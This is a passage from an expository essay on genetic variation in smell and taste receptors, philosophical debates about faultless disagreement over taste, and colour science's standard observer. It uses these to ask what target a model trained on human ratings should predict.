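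Li and colleagues also argue that if the β-ionone variant affected both smells, people's ratings of the two should be correlated, and they were not (the correlation was -0.01). This argument is weaker than it looks because the variants tend to be inherited together, so the ratings should be somewhat correlated even if each smell has its own variant. Given the effects that Li and colleagues measured, the expected correlation is about 0.14 in magnitude, and nearly the same whether the smells share a variant or not.

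Förster and colleagues also found that a variant in this stretch of the genome was associated with the ability to name the smell of pineapple. β-Ionone is not a main component of pineapple's smell, but the felt-tip pen used for pineapple in the test contains the musk Galaxolide. Some people may therefore have failed to recognise the pen's smell because they did not smell the musk, and might still recognise a real pineapple.

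### Testing the receptor in cells

In a cell test, researchers put the receptor gene into cells that don't normally have it, along with a second gene that makes the cells glow when the receptor responds. They add the taste or smell compound at several concentrations and compare the gene's variants. This kind of test settled the question about PTC, because only cells with TAS2R38 responded, and those with the nontasters' form of it did not.

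Cell tests also show how common such differences are. In a 2013 survey of 27 smell receptors, 63 percent had variants that changed the response. The researchers then worked out which variants 1,092 people from around the world carried. Each person has two copies of each gene, so comparing two people means comparing 54 pairs of copies, and on average at least 16 of those pairs differed in function. Li and colleagues, like many others, cite this result when they say that two people differ at about 30 percent of their receptor gene copies. Applying that figure to all 400 receptors assumes that the 27 are typical, but they were the ones for which researchers had found a matching odorant.

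A response in a dish shows that a receptor can detect an odorant, but not that people rely on that receptor to smell it. When Menashe and colleagues put OR11H7P into frog eggs, the eggs responded to isovaleric acid, but so did eggs with either of the two receptors whose genes flank it. The eggs also needed a concentration about a thousand times higher than the most sensitive participants could detect. The mucus and moving air in a nose may help explain this difference.

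When a receptor doesn't respond in a dish, the result is even harder to interpret. None of the receptors that Li and colleagues tested, including OR4D6, responded to Galaxolide, but Galaxolide dissolves poorly in the liquid that surrounds the cells. The evidence for OR4D6 therefore comes entirely from the ratings. It is still strong because, with few exceptions, people with two copies of the weak form couldn't smell Galaxolide at all.

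### Repeating the study elsewhere

Li and colleagues retested six of their ten odours in 364 people of mixed ancestry in New York, using a different method to present them. They found the links for Galaxolide, β-ionone and an underarm odorant again, so these links are unlikely to be due to chance or to some habit peculiar to Chinese raters.

Other links held up less well. The link between OR1A1 and how strong caproic acid smelled reappeared in New York, but in the opposite direction. The link between the gene OR2J3 and the grassy odorant cis-3-hexen-1-ol was weak in China and absent in New York.

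Most of the known variants should be present in different populations. Li and colleagues looked up 29 variants that researchers had linked to smell and found that 24 were over 100,000 years old, which is older than the split between the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians. For 21 of the 29, the newer form was the less sensitive one. Populations differ in how common each form is. The weak form of OR5A1, a gene that affects how well people smell violets, makes up 44 percent of gene copies in African populations, 69 percent in European ones and 76 percent in East Asian ones. A company that tests a violet-scented drink in Lagos and sells it in Shanghai should expect a smaller share of customers than testers to notice the scent.

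### Androstenone and OR7D4

Researchers can also start by testing receptors in cells. In 2007, Keller, Zhuang and colleagues exposed 337 human smell receptors to androstenone, and only OR7D4 responded strongly (*Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception*). They then sequenced the OR7D4 gene in 412 New Yorkers from the project that produced the ratings of 66 odours described earlier.

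The gene has two common forms, a working one called RT and a severely impaired one called WM, which differ at two amino acids. Of the participants, 255 had two RT copies, 100 had one of each and only 10 had two WM copies. People with one of each rated androstenone and the related androstadienone as weaker than people with two RT copies did, but the two groups' strength ratings did not differ for any of the other 64 odours. People with one of each were also less likely to call androstenone "sickening" and more likely to say that it smelled of vanilla.

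Two rarer variants strengthen the case. One impairs the receptor, and its ten carriers tended to find the steroids weaker and more pleasant. The other makes the receptor more responsive, and its seven carriers tended to find them stronger and less pleasant. These groups are tiny, but the ratings would be unlikely to follow the receptor's responsiveness in both directions if the receptor didn't affect them.

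Some people with two WM copies could smell androstenone, and some with two RT copies could not. Keller and colleagues conclude that a working OR7D4 is neither necessary nor sufficient for smelling it, and that at least one other receptor probably contributes. People with one WM copy also differed slightly in how pleasant they found vanillin and octyl acetate, which don't activate OR7D4, perhaps because the groups also differed in ancestry, which correlates with OR7D4 genotype.

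Some accounts of these results reverse the two forms, so anyone using them should check which is which. The review *Genetic basis of olfactory cognition* describes the two changes that impair the receptor as "R88W, T133M; hence 'RT'". But R88W means that the R at position 88 has become a W, and T133M means that the T at position 133 has become an M, so the impaired form is WM. The error may come from the original paper's own summary, which contains the same words as quoted in Discover's *A world of sensory difference*. A developer who copied the wrong label into a dataset would predict a strong smell for the people least likely to notice it.

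The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An early estimate was that OR7D4 explained 39 percent of the variation in how strong people find androstenone. Li and colleagues found that the difference between RT and WM explained 2.5 percent among their Han Chinese participants. In their New York group, it had no clear effect on strength, though it did affect pleasantness. The studies used different concentrations and methods, and the lower figure leaves out the rarer variants. First estimates also tend to be too high, because researchers are more likely to notice and publish an effect when chance has exaggerated it.

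### PTC, PROP and TAS2R38

Geneticists call the taster form of TAS2R38 PAV and the nontaster form AVI, after their amino acids at three positions. In *The Molecular Basis of Individual Differences in Phenylthiocarbamide and Propylthiouracil Bitterness Perception*, Bufe, Breslin and colleagues (2005) put five forms of the receptor into cells and found that each behaved differently. They also tested three of these forms in people, whose sensitivity to PTC, PROP and related compounds closely matched the cells' responses.

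"Taster" and "nontaster" are therefore the ends of a range. Boxer and Garneau (2015), in *Rare haplotypes of the gene TAS2R38 confer bitter taste sensitivity in humans*, studied 97 people with one of the rarer forms and found that three of these forms gave intermediate sensitivity to PROP. People with one PAV and one AVI copy also vary a lot in sensitivity. Some may make more of one form of the protein than the other, a difference that a standard genotype test would not detect.

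*Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* measured how bitter 243 participants found propylthiouracil (PROP), using a scale designed for comparing people. Variants of TAS2R38 explained about 29 percent of the variation in their ratings, so even the best-known taste gene left most of it unexplained. Variants of a second receptor, TAS2R4, explained another 7 to 8 percent. That result is less certain, because one laboratory found that PROP activates TAS2R4 in cells and a later attempt did not reproduce this.

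The same form of the same gene can also make a person a nontaster of one substance and a taster of another. Some people find the berries of the Asian tree *Antidesma bunius* bitter, but people with two PAV copies, who are the most sensitive to PTC, never do, according to *Perceived Bitterness of Antidesma bunius Berries Is Inversely Related to hTAS2R38-PAV Diplotype*. No other bitter substance is known to show this reversal, but it is still a good reason to name the substance when calling someone a "nontaster."

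### When the cells and the ratings disagree

Trans-3-methyl-2-hexenoic acid gives underarm odour its typical smell, but up to a quarter of people can't smell it. Li and colleagues linked differences in people's ratings of the acid to a variant of the receptor OR51B2. People with two copies of the variant found the acid stronger, by 13 percent of the scale in the Chinese group and 21 percent in New York. This was unexpected, because in cells the standard form of the receptor responded to the acid and the variant did not.

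The result in people is hard to dismiss because it appeared in two populations studied with different methods. Li and colleagues suspect the cell tests, since the cells may not reproduce conditions in the nose, and note that such tests have failed to support genetic links before. Fine mapping may also have picked the wrong variant. The strongest signal in the Chinese group lay outside the receptor genes, at a site that affects how much of another receptor, OR52A1, the body makes, but OR52A1 did not respond to the acid either. A working OR51B2 could conceivably dampen the signal from other receptors, so that losing it makes the smell stronger, but nobody has shown this for OR51B2.

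Cell tests of a receptor usually agree with people's ratings of smells. Trimmer, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception*, sequenced the receptor genes of 332 people and identified ten cases in which a receptor's response in cells was associated with people's ratings. In eight of the ten, a weaker receptor response meant a weaker smell. Monell Center's *Do You Smell What I Smell?* (2019) gives the example of OR11A1, which detects an earthy odorant found in beets and may explain why some people complain that beets taste of dirt. Cell tests are therefore a decent guide, but a developer who used them to fill in missing ratings would get some odorants backwards.

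### Why the percentages differ so much

The table lists the share of variation that each receptor gene explained. Where it gives two figures from Li and colleagues, the first is for the Han Chinese group and the second is for the New York group.

| Gene | Substance | What people did | Share explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR5A1 | β-ionone | detected it | over 96% | Jaeger and colleagues |
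| OR5A1 | β-ionone | rated its strength | 21.6%, 31.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OR4D6 | Galaxolide | rated its strength | 13.3%, 7.5% | Li and colleagues |
| OR51B2 | underarm acid | rated its strength | 4.1%, 10.0% | Li and colleagues |
| OR7D4 (RT or WM) | androstenone | rated its strength | 2.5% (Han Chinese only) | Li and colleagues |
| OR10G4 | guaiacol | rated its strength | 15% | Dikeçligil and Gottfried |
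| OR10G4 | guaiacol | rated its pleasantness | over 10% | Dikeçligil and Gottfried |
| OR11H7P | isovaleric acid | detected it | 8% | Menashe and colleagues |
| TAS2R38 | PROP | rated its bitterness | 29% | *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* |

The same β-ionone variant explains nearly all of the variation in one row and less than a third in the next. An obvious possible reason is noise, such as lapses of attention, which no gene can explain. Menashe and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their thresholds for isovaleric acid to noise and 8 percent to the gene, leaving some 40 percent unexplained. They appear to have estimated the noise by squaring their retest correlation of 0.73. But if each measurement is a stable value plus independent noise, the correlation itself is the stable share of the variation. Noise would then account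 for only 27 percent, and 65 percent would remain unexplained.

By the same reasoning, noise can't account for the gap in β-ionone. When participants in China rated an odour twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.75, so about a quarter of the variation was noise. Excluding that quarter would raise the variant's share from 21.6 to about 29 percent, still far below 96.

Most of the gap probably arises because detecting β-ionone and judging its strength are different tasks. At the lowest concentrations a person can smell, only the most sensitive receptor is likely to respond, so a fault in it has a large effect. At higher concentrations, other receptors can respond too. This may also be why the link between OR2J3 and cis-3-hexen-1-ol is so hard to reproduce. The researchers who discovered the link measured detection thresholds, while two teams that failed to find it asked about strength. Li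 and colleagues also converted each person's ratings into ranks, so β-ionone's rank depended partly on how strongly the person smelled the other odors.

β-Ionone is also an extreme case, which researchers chose because people were known to differ so much in their sensitivity to it. In a news report that Weizmann USA reprinted, a New Zealand team tested 187 people's sensitivity to ten food odorants, among them the smells of apples, violets and blue cheese. It found convincing gene regions for four of the ten. Trimmer and colleagues examined 276 measures of smell, and for 15 of them they could explain between 10 and 20 percent of the variation. Even that took the person's ancestry, age and gender as well as the receptor gene.

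A variant can explain a small percentage of the variation in a population and still have a large effect on the people who carry it. In the study by Förster and colleagues, each copy of a rare variant of the receptor gene TAAR5 cut the odds of correctly naming the smell of fish to about a quarter. Only one gene copy in 80 carries the variant, so it explains very little of the variation in the whole population. The percentage also depends on how much people with the same genotype differ. In the Chinese group, having two weak copies instead of two strong ones lowered the rated strength of both β-ionone and androstenone by about a fifth of the scale, but the β-ionone variant explained over eight times as much of the variation as the androstenone variant.

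### Liking, choosing and naming

Every variant that Li and colleagues linked to pleasantness also affected how strong the odor seemed, which suggests that receptor genes change what people like mainly by changing what they sense. The Galaxolide and underarm variants, however, affected strength but had no clear effect on pleasantness. The β-ionone variant clearly affected strength in both populations, but pleasantness only in New York. Perhaps the Chinese participants associated the smell with different things, or the concentration was less suited to revealing a difference in liking.

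Some genetic differences affect which foods people like and choose. Jaeger and colleagues found that people with the sensitive β-ionone genotypes could more easily tell foods and drinks with added β-ionone from those without it. Genotype also affected which emotions people associated with the smell and which products they chose. For taste, the review *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences* reports that people with two PAV copies of TAS2R38 like rocket salad less than people with two AVI copies.

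Naming an odour depends less directly on the receptor. Förster and colleagues combined four studies of up to 21,495 people of European ancestry. Participants sniffed 12 scented pens and chose one of four names for each. Ten regions of the genome, seven of them new, were associated with correctly naming one of five odours (pineapple, cinnamon, fish, orange or lemon). Three of the ten did not pass a stricter test that corrected for the number of odours.

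No region independently affected more than one odour. The region linked to pineapple also appeared to affect the total score, but only because the score included pineapple. Correlations between answers for different odours were 0.2 at most, so knowing that someone failed to recognise cinnamon is little help in predicting whether they would recognise coffee. This makes it hard to sort people into good and bad smellers with one short test. However, the pens share few ingredients, so the test could easily miss receptors that matter for several odours.

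### How much of the difference is genetic

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which genes are involved, for instance by checking whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. Identical twins are more alike in their androstenone thresholds and in how they perceive several bitter tastes.

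Li and colleagues estimated a heritability of 33 percent for the perceived strength of Galaxolide and 25 percent for that of the underarm acid. In the Chinese group, the leading variants explained 13.3 and 4.1 percent of the variation, or about 40 and 16 percent of the genetic contribution. The rest of the genetic contribution presumably comes from other receptors, rare variants and differences in how much of each receptor the body makes.

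The highest heritability that Förster and colleagues found for naming odours was 12 percent, for pineapple among women. Heritability is a share of all the variation, including noise, and a single multiple-choice answer is very noisy, so we can't conclude that the other 88 percent is culture. A person who smells nothing will still pick the right name one time in four, while someone may smell the odour well but not find the word for it. The figure could also change in a population where the genetic variants are more or less common, or where people are less familiar with pineapple.

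Some biological differences don't appear in the receptor genes. *Variation in olfactory neuron repertoires is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated* reports that strains of mice differ greatly in how many smell cells of each type they have, and cites an experiment in which mice with more cells of one type became more sensitive to the odorant those cells detect. If human noses vary in the same way, two people with identical receptor genes could still smell different things. Menashe and colleagues also found that people who were sensitive to one odorant tended to be sensitive to the others, which suggests that some causes, genetic or not, affect the whole sense of smell.

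Aldehydes are a family of odorants common in perfume. In New York, Asian participants found all three aldehydes in the test stronger than white participants did, the largest such difference for any odour there. A follow-up study found no receptor gene to explain it. Li and colleagues then searched the whole genomes of their 1,000 Chinese participants, using two aldehydes and two perfume mixtures, and found no gene either. The cause could be many genes with small effects, or it could be experience. A developer with these ratings would know that the two groups differ on average but not whether a difference in their noses is the reason.

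## Deciding what the model should be right about

Suppose three people drink the same raspberry juice with added β-ionone. Nora has two weak copies of the receptor gene OR5A1 and notices nothing unusual. Omar and Lena smell violets equally strongly, but Omar asks for more and Lena pours hers away. A developer could use genetic tests to explain why Nora differs from the other two, but not to decide whose judgment a model should reproduce.

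"Human judgment" of this juice could mean at least five different things, and a model can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

### Five possible targets

The ratings in this table are invented. They describe how strong people find the smell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target | Example of a prediction | What makes it true | Good for | Whom it misdescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the sample | The juice contains β-ionone | Chemical analysis finds it | Checking recipes, finding contamination | People who can't smell it, if anyone reads it as a description of their experience |
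| The average rating | The average strength is 56 | A large panel from the stated population averages 56 | Comparing many samples | Everyone far from the average |
| The whole distribution of ratings | 60% of people rate it 80 and 40% rate it 20 | Those shares of the population give those ratings | Seeing whether a product will divide customers | No group, but it leaves open which group a given person is in |
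| A defined standard observer | The standard observer's rating is 70 | The standard's published formula gives 70 | Contracts, calibration, comparing laboratories | Anyone whose senses differ from the standard |
| One person's rating | Nora will rate it 20 | Nora rates it 20 | Personal recommendations | Anyone else who receives the same prediction |

A developer should treat the same panel data differently depending on the target. If the target is a fact about the juice, raters serve as measuring instruments, so Nora's failure to smell β-ionone is an error, and the developer should give more weight to people who can smell it, even if they are a small minority. If the target is the average rating, Nora's ratings count as much as anyone else's.

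The average in the table is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, but no one on this panel rated the smell within 20 points of that. A model may still learn to predict 56, because developers commonly train models to minimise squared error, and the average is the single prediction that does so. Predicting 56 for everyone gives an average squared error of 864, compared with 1,440 for predicting 80. If the developer instead penalises the size of the errors without squaring them, 80 does better, with an average error of 24 compared with 28.8 for 56. A model that predicts 80 is exactly right for the majority and 60 points off for everyone else. The choice of penalty, even if made out of habit, therefore affects whether the model predicts the majority's rating or an average that nobody gave.

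The average rating also depends on the population, because weak copies of OR5A1 are more common in some populations than in others. Suppose people inherit their two copies independently, those with two weak copies rate the juice 20, and everyone else rates it 80. The same juice would then average about 68 in African populations, 51 in European ones and 45 in East Asian ones.

Reporting the spread along with the average can still give a wrong picture of the ratings. The panel in the table has an average of 56 and a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of 29. A bell curve with those values would put half of all people within 20 points of the average, but nobody on the panel falls in that range. Predicting the whole distribution avoids this problem, provided that the developer has repeated ratings to separate lasting differences between people from momentary ones.

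Even a prediction about one person can be ambiguous. It may refer to Nora's next rating or to her average rating. Because people's ratings of the same smell change from sniff to sniff, a model can be right about her average and still miss her next rating by a wide margin.

An everyday remark such as "this smells of violets" could express any of the five. Philosophers have long argued about what such remarks mean, and their arguments are useful for deciding which disagreements involve a mistake.

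### Hume and the key in the wine

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Nora is like the people who laughed. She lacks information about the juice, and a chemical analysis can show this just as the key did. The size of the majority doesn't matter. Each of the two men tasted something that no one else noticed, including the other man, so a panel's average rating would probably have indicated that the wine was clean.

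The key would not have helped with Omar and Lena's disagreement. It proved that the wine contained leather, but not that leather makes wine worse. Someone who enjoyed the leathery note would have had no reason to stop.

Hume wanted a standard for liking as well, mainly in literature. He looked for it in the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He thought such people would largely agree because human faculties are much alike when healthy. He notes that a man with a fever would not insist that his palate could judge flavours.

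Receptor genes don't fit this picture well. A fever changes the man's normal state, whereas Nora's nose has always lacked a sensitive β-ionone receptor. We also can't pick out one genotype as the healthy one. The people who are most sensitive to PTC can't taste the bitterness that some others find in *Antidesma* berries, and practically everyone lacks some working smell receptors. An ideal critic of smells would have to be a team whose members made up for one another's missing receptors. Such a team would be good at identifying what is in the juice but poor at predicting what customers will notice. Hume remarks that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends.

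Hume also accepts that some differences don't come from defects. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it is futile to look for a standard when a difference is "entirely blameless on both sides". Omar and Lena may be in this position, but Hume would probably first ask whether Lena had ever tried a violet-scented drink. His approach suggests letting panelists try a sample several times and compare it with others, then treating only the differences that remain as matters of taste.

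### Whether anyone has to be wrong

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither has made a mistake. Most people would say that Omar and Lena disagree in this way when he calls the juice tasty and she says it isn't. But a short argument seems to prove this impossible. If the juice is tasty, Lena believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Omar does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

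The argument works well for the question of whether the juice contains β-ionone. If Nora says it contains none, she is wrong, though she may be blameless in the sense that she sniffed carefully and reported honestly. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that in at least some faultless disagreements, one side believes something false but has followed the rules for forming beliefs. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) counts relying on defective evidence as a fault, along with slips such as pressing a wrong key when calculating a tip. On that view, Nora may be at fault even though she took every care, and she certainly is if she keeps insisting after a test has shown that she can't smell β-ionone.

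It is much harder to believe that Omar or Lena must be wrong, because they have the same information and tasted the juice with the same care. Kölbel objects that if one of them is mistaken, there must be a fact about tastiness that people can get wrong even with a flawless method, which he finds puzzling. MacFarlane (2006) argues in *Relativism and Disagreement* that people also don't behave as if there were such a fact. Colour-blind people are cautious about calling things red, but hardly anyone hesitates to call a food delicious because others dislike it. He argues elsewhere that if tastiness were an objective fact, people would be judging it by an obviously unreliable method. Davies replies that this argument fails for "not tasty" in at least one setting, where speakers don't simply go by their own liking.

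A practical way to tell Nora's case from Lena's is to ask whether learning about the disagreement gives anyone a reason to change their mind. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that the faultless disagreements relativists describe never rationally require anyone to do so. When Nora hears that most people smell violets in the juice, she should become less sure that it contains nothing unusual. Omar has no similar reason to doubt that it is tasty when he hears that Lena hates it.

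### "Tasty" and "tasty to me"

The simplest way for both Omar and Lena to be right is for "tasty" to mean "tasty to me". Philosophers call this view contextualism, because what the word conveys depends on who is speaking. Omar then means that he likes the juice, Lena means that she doesn't, and both remarks are true.

The trouble is that Omar and Lena no longer disagree. MacFarlane compares such an exchange to one in which he says "My name is John" and someone else answers "My name is not John". Kölbel raises another difficulty. In his example, someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, but changes his mind by Wednesday. He will want to say that his Monday belief was false, although he did prefer Matisse then. He could not say this if believing that Matisse is better were the same as believing that he prefers Matisse.

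Contextualists can answer that "tasty" often means "tasty to us", so Omar and Lena are arguing about a standard they share. In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) doubts this, because a woman who hates a roller coaster won't accept that it is fun when a survey shows that others enjoy it. A panel's average could likewise show Lena how many people like the juice but would not convince her that it is tasty. MacFarlane adds that he now disagrees with his opinion of fish sticks at age ten, even though he is not in a conversation with his younger self.

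These objections have not ended the debate. Zakkou defends contextualism about taste at book length in *Faultless Disagreement*. *Binding, Genericity, and Predicates of Personal Taste* argues that the linguistic evidence also favours it, because "tasty" behaves like "local", whose meaning depends on an unstated place.

Relativists try to keep both the disagreement and the blamelessness. In Lasersohn's version, Omar affirms and Lena denies the same statement, but its truth depends on a possible world, a time and a person, whom he calls the judge. Changing the judge can change whether "the chili is tasty" is true, but not whether "the chili contains pork" is true. Two statements contradict each other if no combination of world, time and judge makes both true, so "the juice is tasty" and "the juice is not tasty" are contradictory even though one is true for Omar and the other is true for Lena.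 Kölbel similarly blocks the proof that someone must be mistaken, by holding that a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective.

MacFarlane thinks that real disagreement needs more than this. If you say at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I say at 3 p.m. that he isn't, we haven't disagreed, because we were talking about different times. Omar and Lena would also be talking past each other if the accuracy of each remark depended only on the speaker's own taste. In MacFarlane's version, whoever assesses a remark judges it by their own taste, so Omar and Lena can each correctly call the other's remark inaccurate. He suggests that people still argue about taste because disagreement is uncomfortable and pushes them towards shared tastes. That pressure might lead Lena to like violets, but it can't make Nora's receptor more sensitive.

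Developers who want to predict ratings don't have to settle this dispute. Wyatt and Ulatowski's *Taste predicates and retraction data* describes a large body of research on such words, spanning 20 years. Contextualists and relativists agree that whether something is tasty depends on a person as well as on the food, which is the point that matters most for prediction. A model that receives only a description of the juice can predict an average or a distribution, but it needs information about Lena to predict whether the juice is tasty to her.

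The dispute matters more for how a chatbot should answer "Is this juice tasty?" Lasersohn observes that people usually go by their own taste when they make a statement, but normally mean the listener's when they ask a question. Someone who asks "Is this fun?" on a roller coaster wants to know whether the other person is enjoying it. A chatbot has no palate, so it has to base its answer on somebody else's. Its answer would be clearer if it named the people concerned, as in "most people on this panel liked it" or "you will probably like it".

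Lasersohn argues that a colour-blind person can be wrong to call a car red, but someone with an unusual tongue who likes a chili is justified in calling it tasty. By the same reasoning, Nora is right that she enjoys the juice, even though she is wrong about what it contains. A developer who replaced her strength ratings with those of more sensitive people would have more accurate data about the juice but less accurate data about Nora.

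Some disagreements about taste involve a mistake. Hume thought that ranking the poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, argues that relativists struggle to explain where blameless disagreement ends, and develops a rival theory from two of Hume's principles. On a panel, Lena's rating can be wrong even as a report of her own taste if she has a heavy cold or mixes up two glasses.

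Words like "strong" and "bitter" fall between "contains pork" and "tasty". If Omar calls the smell strong and Nora calls it weak, a chemist can measure the amount of β-ionone, but not how strong that amount should smell. Colour raises the same problem, and manufacturers of paint, lamps and screens needed an answer they could all use.

### How colour science defined an observer

In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted a "standard observer", an imaginary person whose colour vision is defined by three published curves. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* retraces the work behind it. In the 1920s, W. D. Wright and J. Guild independently asked people to match colours. In Wright's version, one half of a small square showed light of a single wavelength, and the person adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light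 in the other half until the two looked the same. Wright tested ten people with normal colour vision, and Guild tested seven. Their results were almost identical when expressed in terms of the same three lights, so Guild averaged them.

Individual observers agreed less closely than the two averages did, at least about white. When Wright's observers matched a standard white light, the share of red in their mixtures ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54. They differed because people have different amounts of yellow pigment at the centre of the retina. Wright used the averages, 0.243 for red and 0.410 for green, in his later calculations.

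The curves give the amounts of red, green and blue that the standard observer needs to match each wavelength. Two lights match, by definition, if adding up these amounts over all the wavelengths in each light gives the same three totals. A factory and its customer can therefore settle an argument about a colour through measurement and arithmetic, without anybody looking at the sample. The standard doesn't cover how red a light looks or whether people like it. The observers only had to match lights, so they didn't need to share a rating scale, and the lack of a shared scale is what makes ratings of taste so hard to compare.

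Two lights can have the same totals but contain quite different wavelengths. Whether they look the same to a particular person depends on how closely that person's eyes follow the standard curves. Sarkar, Blondé and colleagues write in *Modern Displays* that a later version of the standard, from 1964, served industry well until recently. The difficulty grew with displays that mix colours from narrow bands of red, green and blue, because small differences between people's eyes can have a large effect on these displays.

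Meininger, Lynch and colleagues write in *Using Categorical Observers to Minimize Metameric Failures on Wide Color Gamut Displays* that two displays with the same 1931 values may look different to some observers, and possibly to all. Manufacturers still commonly calibrate displays to the 1931 standard. Poynton notes in *Metamerism* (2026) that about 8 percent of males have a colour vision deficiency, which puts them especially far from the standard. Researchers are still testing how well different versions of the standard work. *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied* (2026) compared the 1931, 1964 and 2006 versions with 9,300 matches that 30 observers made across several types of display.

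### From one observer to many

Colour scientists have long known that a single observer can't represent the variation between people. *Variability of Spectral Tristimulus Values* treats each person's match as the sum of a population value, a personal deviation and an error, much like the sum used earlier for odour ratings. In 1989 the CIE proposed a "standard deviate observer" to describe how far people's matches differ, but several researchers found that it greatly understated the differences.

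*Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) added individual differences to the CIE's 2006 observer, which already depended on age and on the size of the coloured area. The model has eight further settings. Two adjust the density of pigment in the lens and at the centre of the retina. The other six adjust, for each of the three types of colour-sensitive cell, or cone, the density of its light-sensitive pigment and the wavelength to which it responds best. When all eight are zero, the model gives the average observer.

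Asano and colleagues took the typical range of each setting from earlier studies of human eyes. They then simulated 10,000 people and compared the spread of their colour matches with that of 75 real people. The simulated matches varied more than the real ones, probably because the published ranges included measurement error as well as real differences. Halving the ranges for the cones, while leaving those for the lens and retina almost unchanged, gave the best fit.

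Asano and colleagues then tested the model on three other groups, of 49, 76 and 113 people. The predicted spread of matches ranged from 5 percent too small to 22 percent too large. Statistical tests showed differences between real and simulated variation for 72 of 105 measurements in one group and 9 of 10 in another. They consider the model accurate enough for practical use because the average error in the group of 76 was about as large as the variation in one person's repeated matches.

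The model can simulate a realistic group of people for any mix of ages, which corresponds to predicting a whole distribution. It can't identify which of them sees the way Nora does unless somebody measures her eyes or her colour matches. According to Asano and colleagues, age is the most important influence on lens density but explains only about half of the variation in it. The simulated group also excludes colour-blind people, because the model covers only normal colour vision.

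Meininger and colleagues propose sorting observers into categories, as a compromise between using one standard for everyone and measuring each person separately. *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* describes how the standard observer can still be used as a "referee" to quantify how differently two people see the same display.

A standard nose would be harder to define, partly because smell depends on about 400 types of receptor, whereas colour vision depends on three types of cone. The CIE could also start with people who had normal colour vision, but nearly everyone probably has at least one specific anosmia. Receptor variants can also divide people into distinct groups, whereas Asano and colleagues assume that each of their settings follows a bell curve, with most people fairly close to the average. Averaging people who can smell violets with people who can't would again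 produce a result that matches neither group.

Categories would suit smell better. A standard could define one observer who smells β-ionone and one who doesn't, and manufacturers could report results for both. Twenty such divisions would produce over a million combinations, though, so a workable standard could include only the few that matter most for a given product. An agreed standard could still be inaccurate, so developers would also have to check how well each category predicted real people's judgments.

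### Moral and political judgments

Developers also train chatbots on people's judgments of what is fair, offensive or politically balanced. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual methods treat this disagreement, too, as noise around one common truth. That assumption fails for smell, but its failure there does not by itself show that people who disagree about values are both right in their own way.

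For that to follow, their disagreement would have to resemble Omar and Lena's. It would have to remain after both sides had the same information and had thought carefully, and neither side could have missed some further fact. Kölbel's explanation of blameless disagreement suggests that a moral judgment would also have to depend on the person who makes it, in a similar way to a judgment of taste. Someone who believes that sardines are tasty should normally feel some wish to eat them, and whether that wish is appropriate depends on the person's own constitution. He therefore thinks it would be crazy to demand that everyone agree about sardines.

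Some philosophers think moral disagreements can be like this. Kölbel lists moral value among the topics on which people might disagree without fault. Smith (2012), in *Relativism about Truth and Predicates of Taste*, describes the traditional argument, which starts from disputes that nobody can resolve. There may be no neutral way to decide who is right, and relativists conclude that each side is entitled to judge by its own moral code. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people who believe in moral facts can accept a milder version, in which "blameless" refers to how people arrive at their beliefs. One side could then be wrong through no fault of its own, which is closer to Nora's situation than to Lena's.

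Hume accepts that readers may differ over Ovid and Tacitus, but he is less tolerant of differences in morals. He excuses ancient poets for showing princesses who fetch water from the spring, because customs change. But he counts it as a flaw when a poet describes vicious behaviour without showing disapproval, and he thinks a man confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer. This describes fairly well how people feel about their moral convictions, but it does little to show who is right, since people on both sides of a dispute can feel equally confident.

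Kölbel's condition gives a better argument against the comparison. Omar can drink the juice while Lena has water. But if they disagree about whether an employer may read its workers' private messages, they can't both have their way, and the workers have more at stake than either of them. Whether the employer may read the messages does not seem to depend on Omar's or Lena's constitution.

Treating such questions as matters of taste would also remove a reason to discuss them. Kölbel agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people usually argue because they assume one side must be mistaken, and that arguing helps them pool what they know. This matters less when they disagree about sardines than when they disagree about a law. Discussion can change moral views more easily than tastes, but the difference is only one of degree. Some moral convictions hardly ever change, and people sometimes learn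 to like a food.

Some disagreements among people who rate chatbot answers are more like the one between Nora and Omar. A rater may not recognise a slur because she has never met the people it insults, while others recognise it at once. She lacks information, and explaining the slur to her is easier than repairing a receptor. In such cases a minority may be right, like the two men who tasted the wine, and a developer who trusted the majority would lose what the minority had noticed.

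Apparent agreement can also mislead developers. Hume observes that writers of all nations praise justice and prudence, partly because the words express praise, but differ much more about which actions deserve those names. Raters who all want a chatbot to be "fair" may likewise agree on little more than the word. Developers would learn more by asking raters to judge particular answers and explain their reasons, which would show how much of their disagreement was about facts. If the raters still disagreed once they had the same facts, the analogy with smell would be a reason to record both views, but not evidence that both were right.

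## Predicting what one person will sense and like

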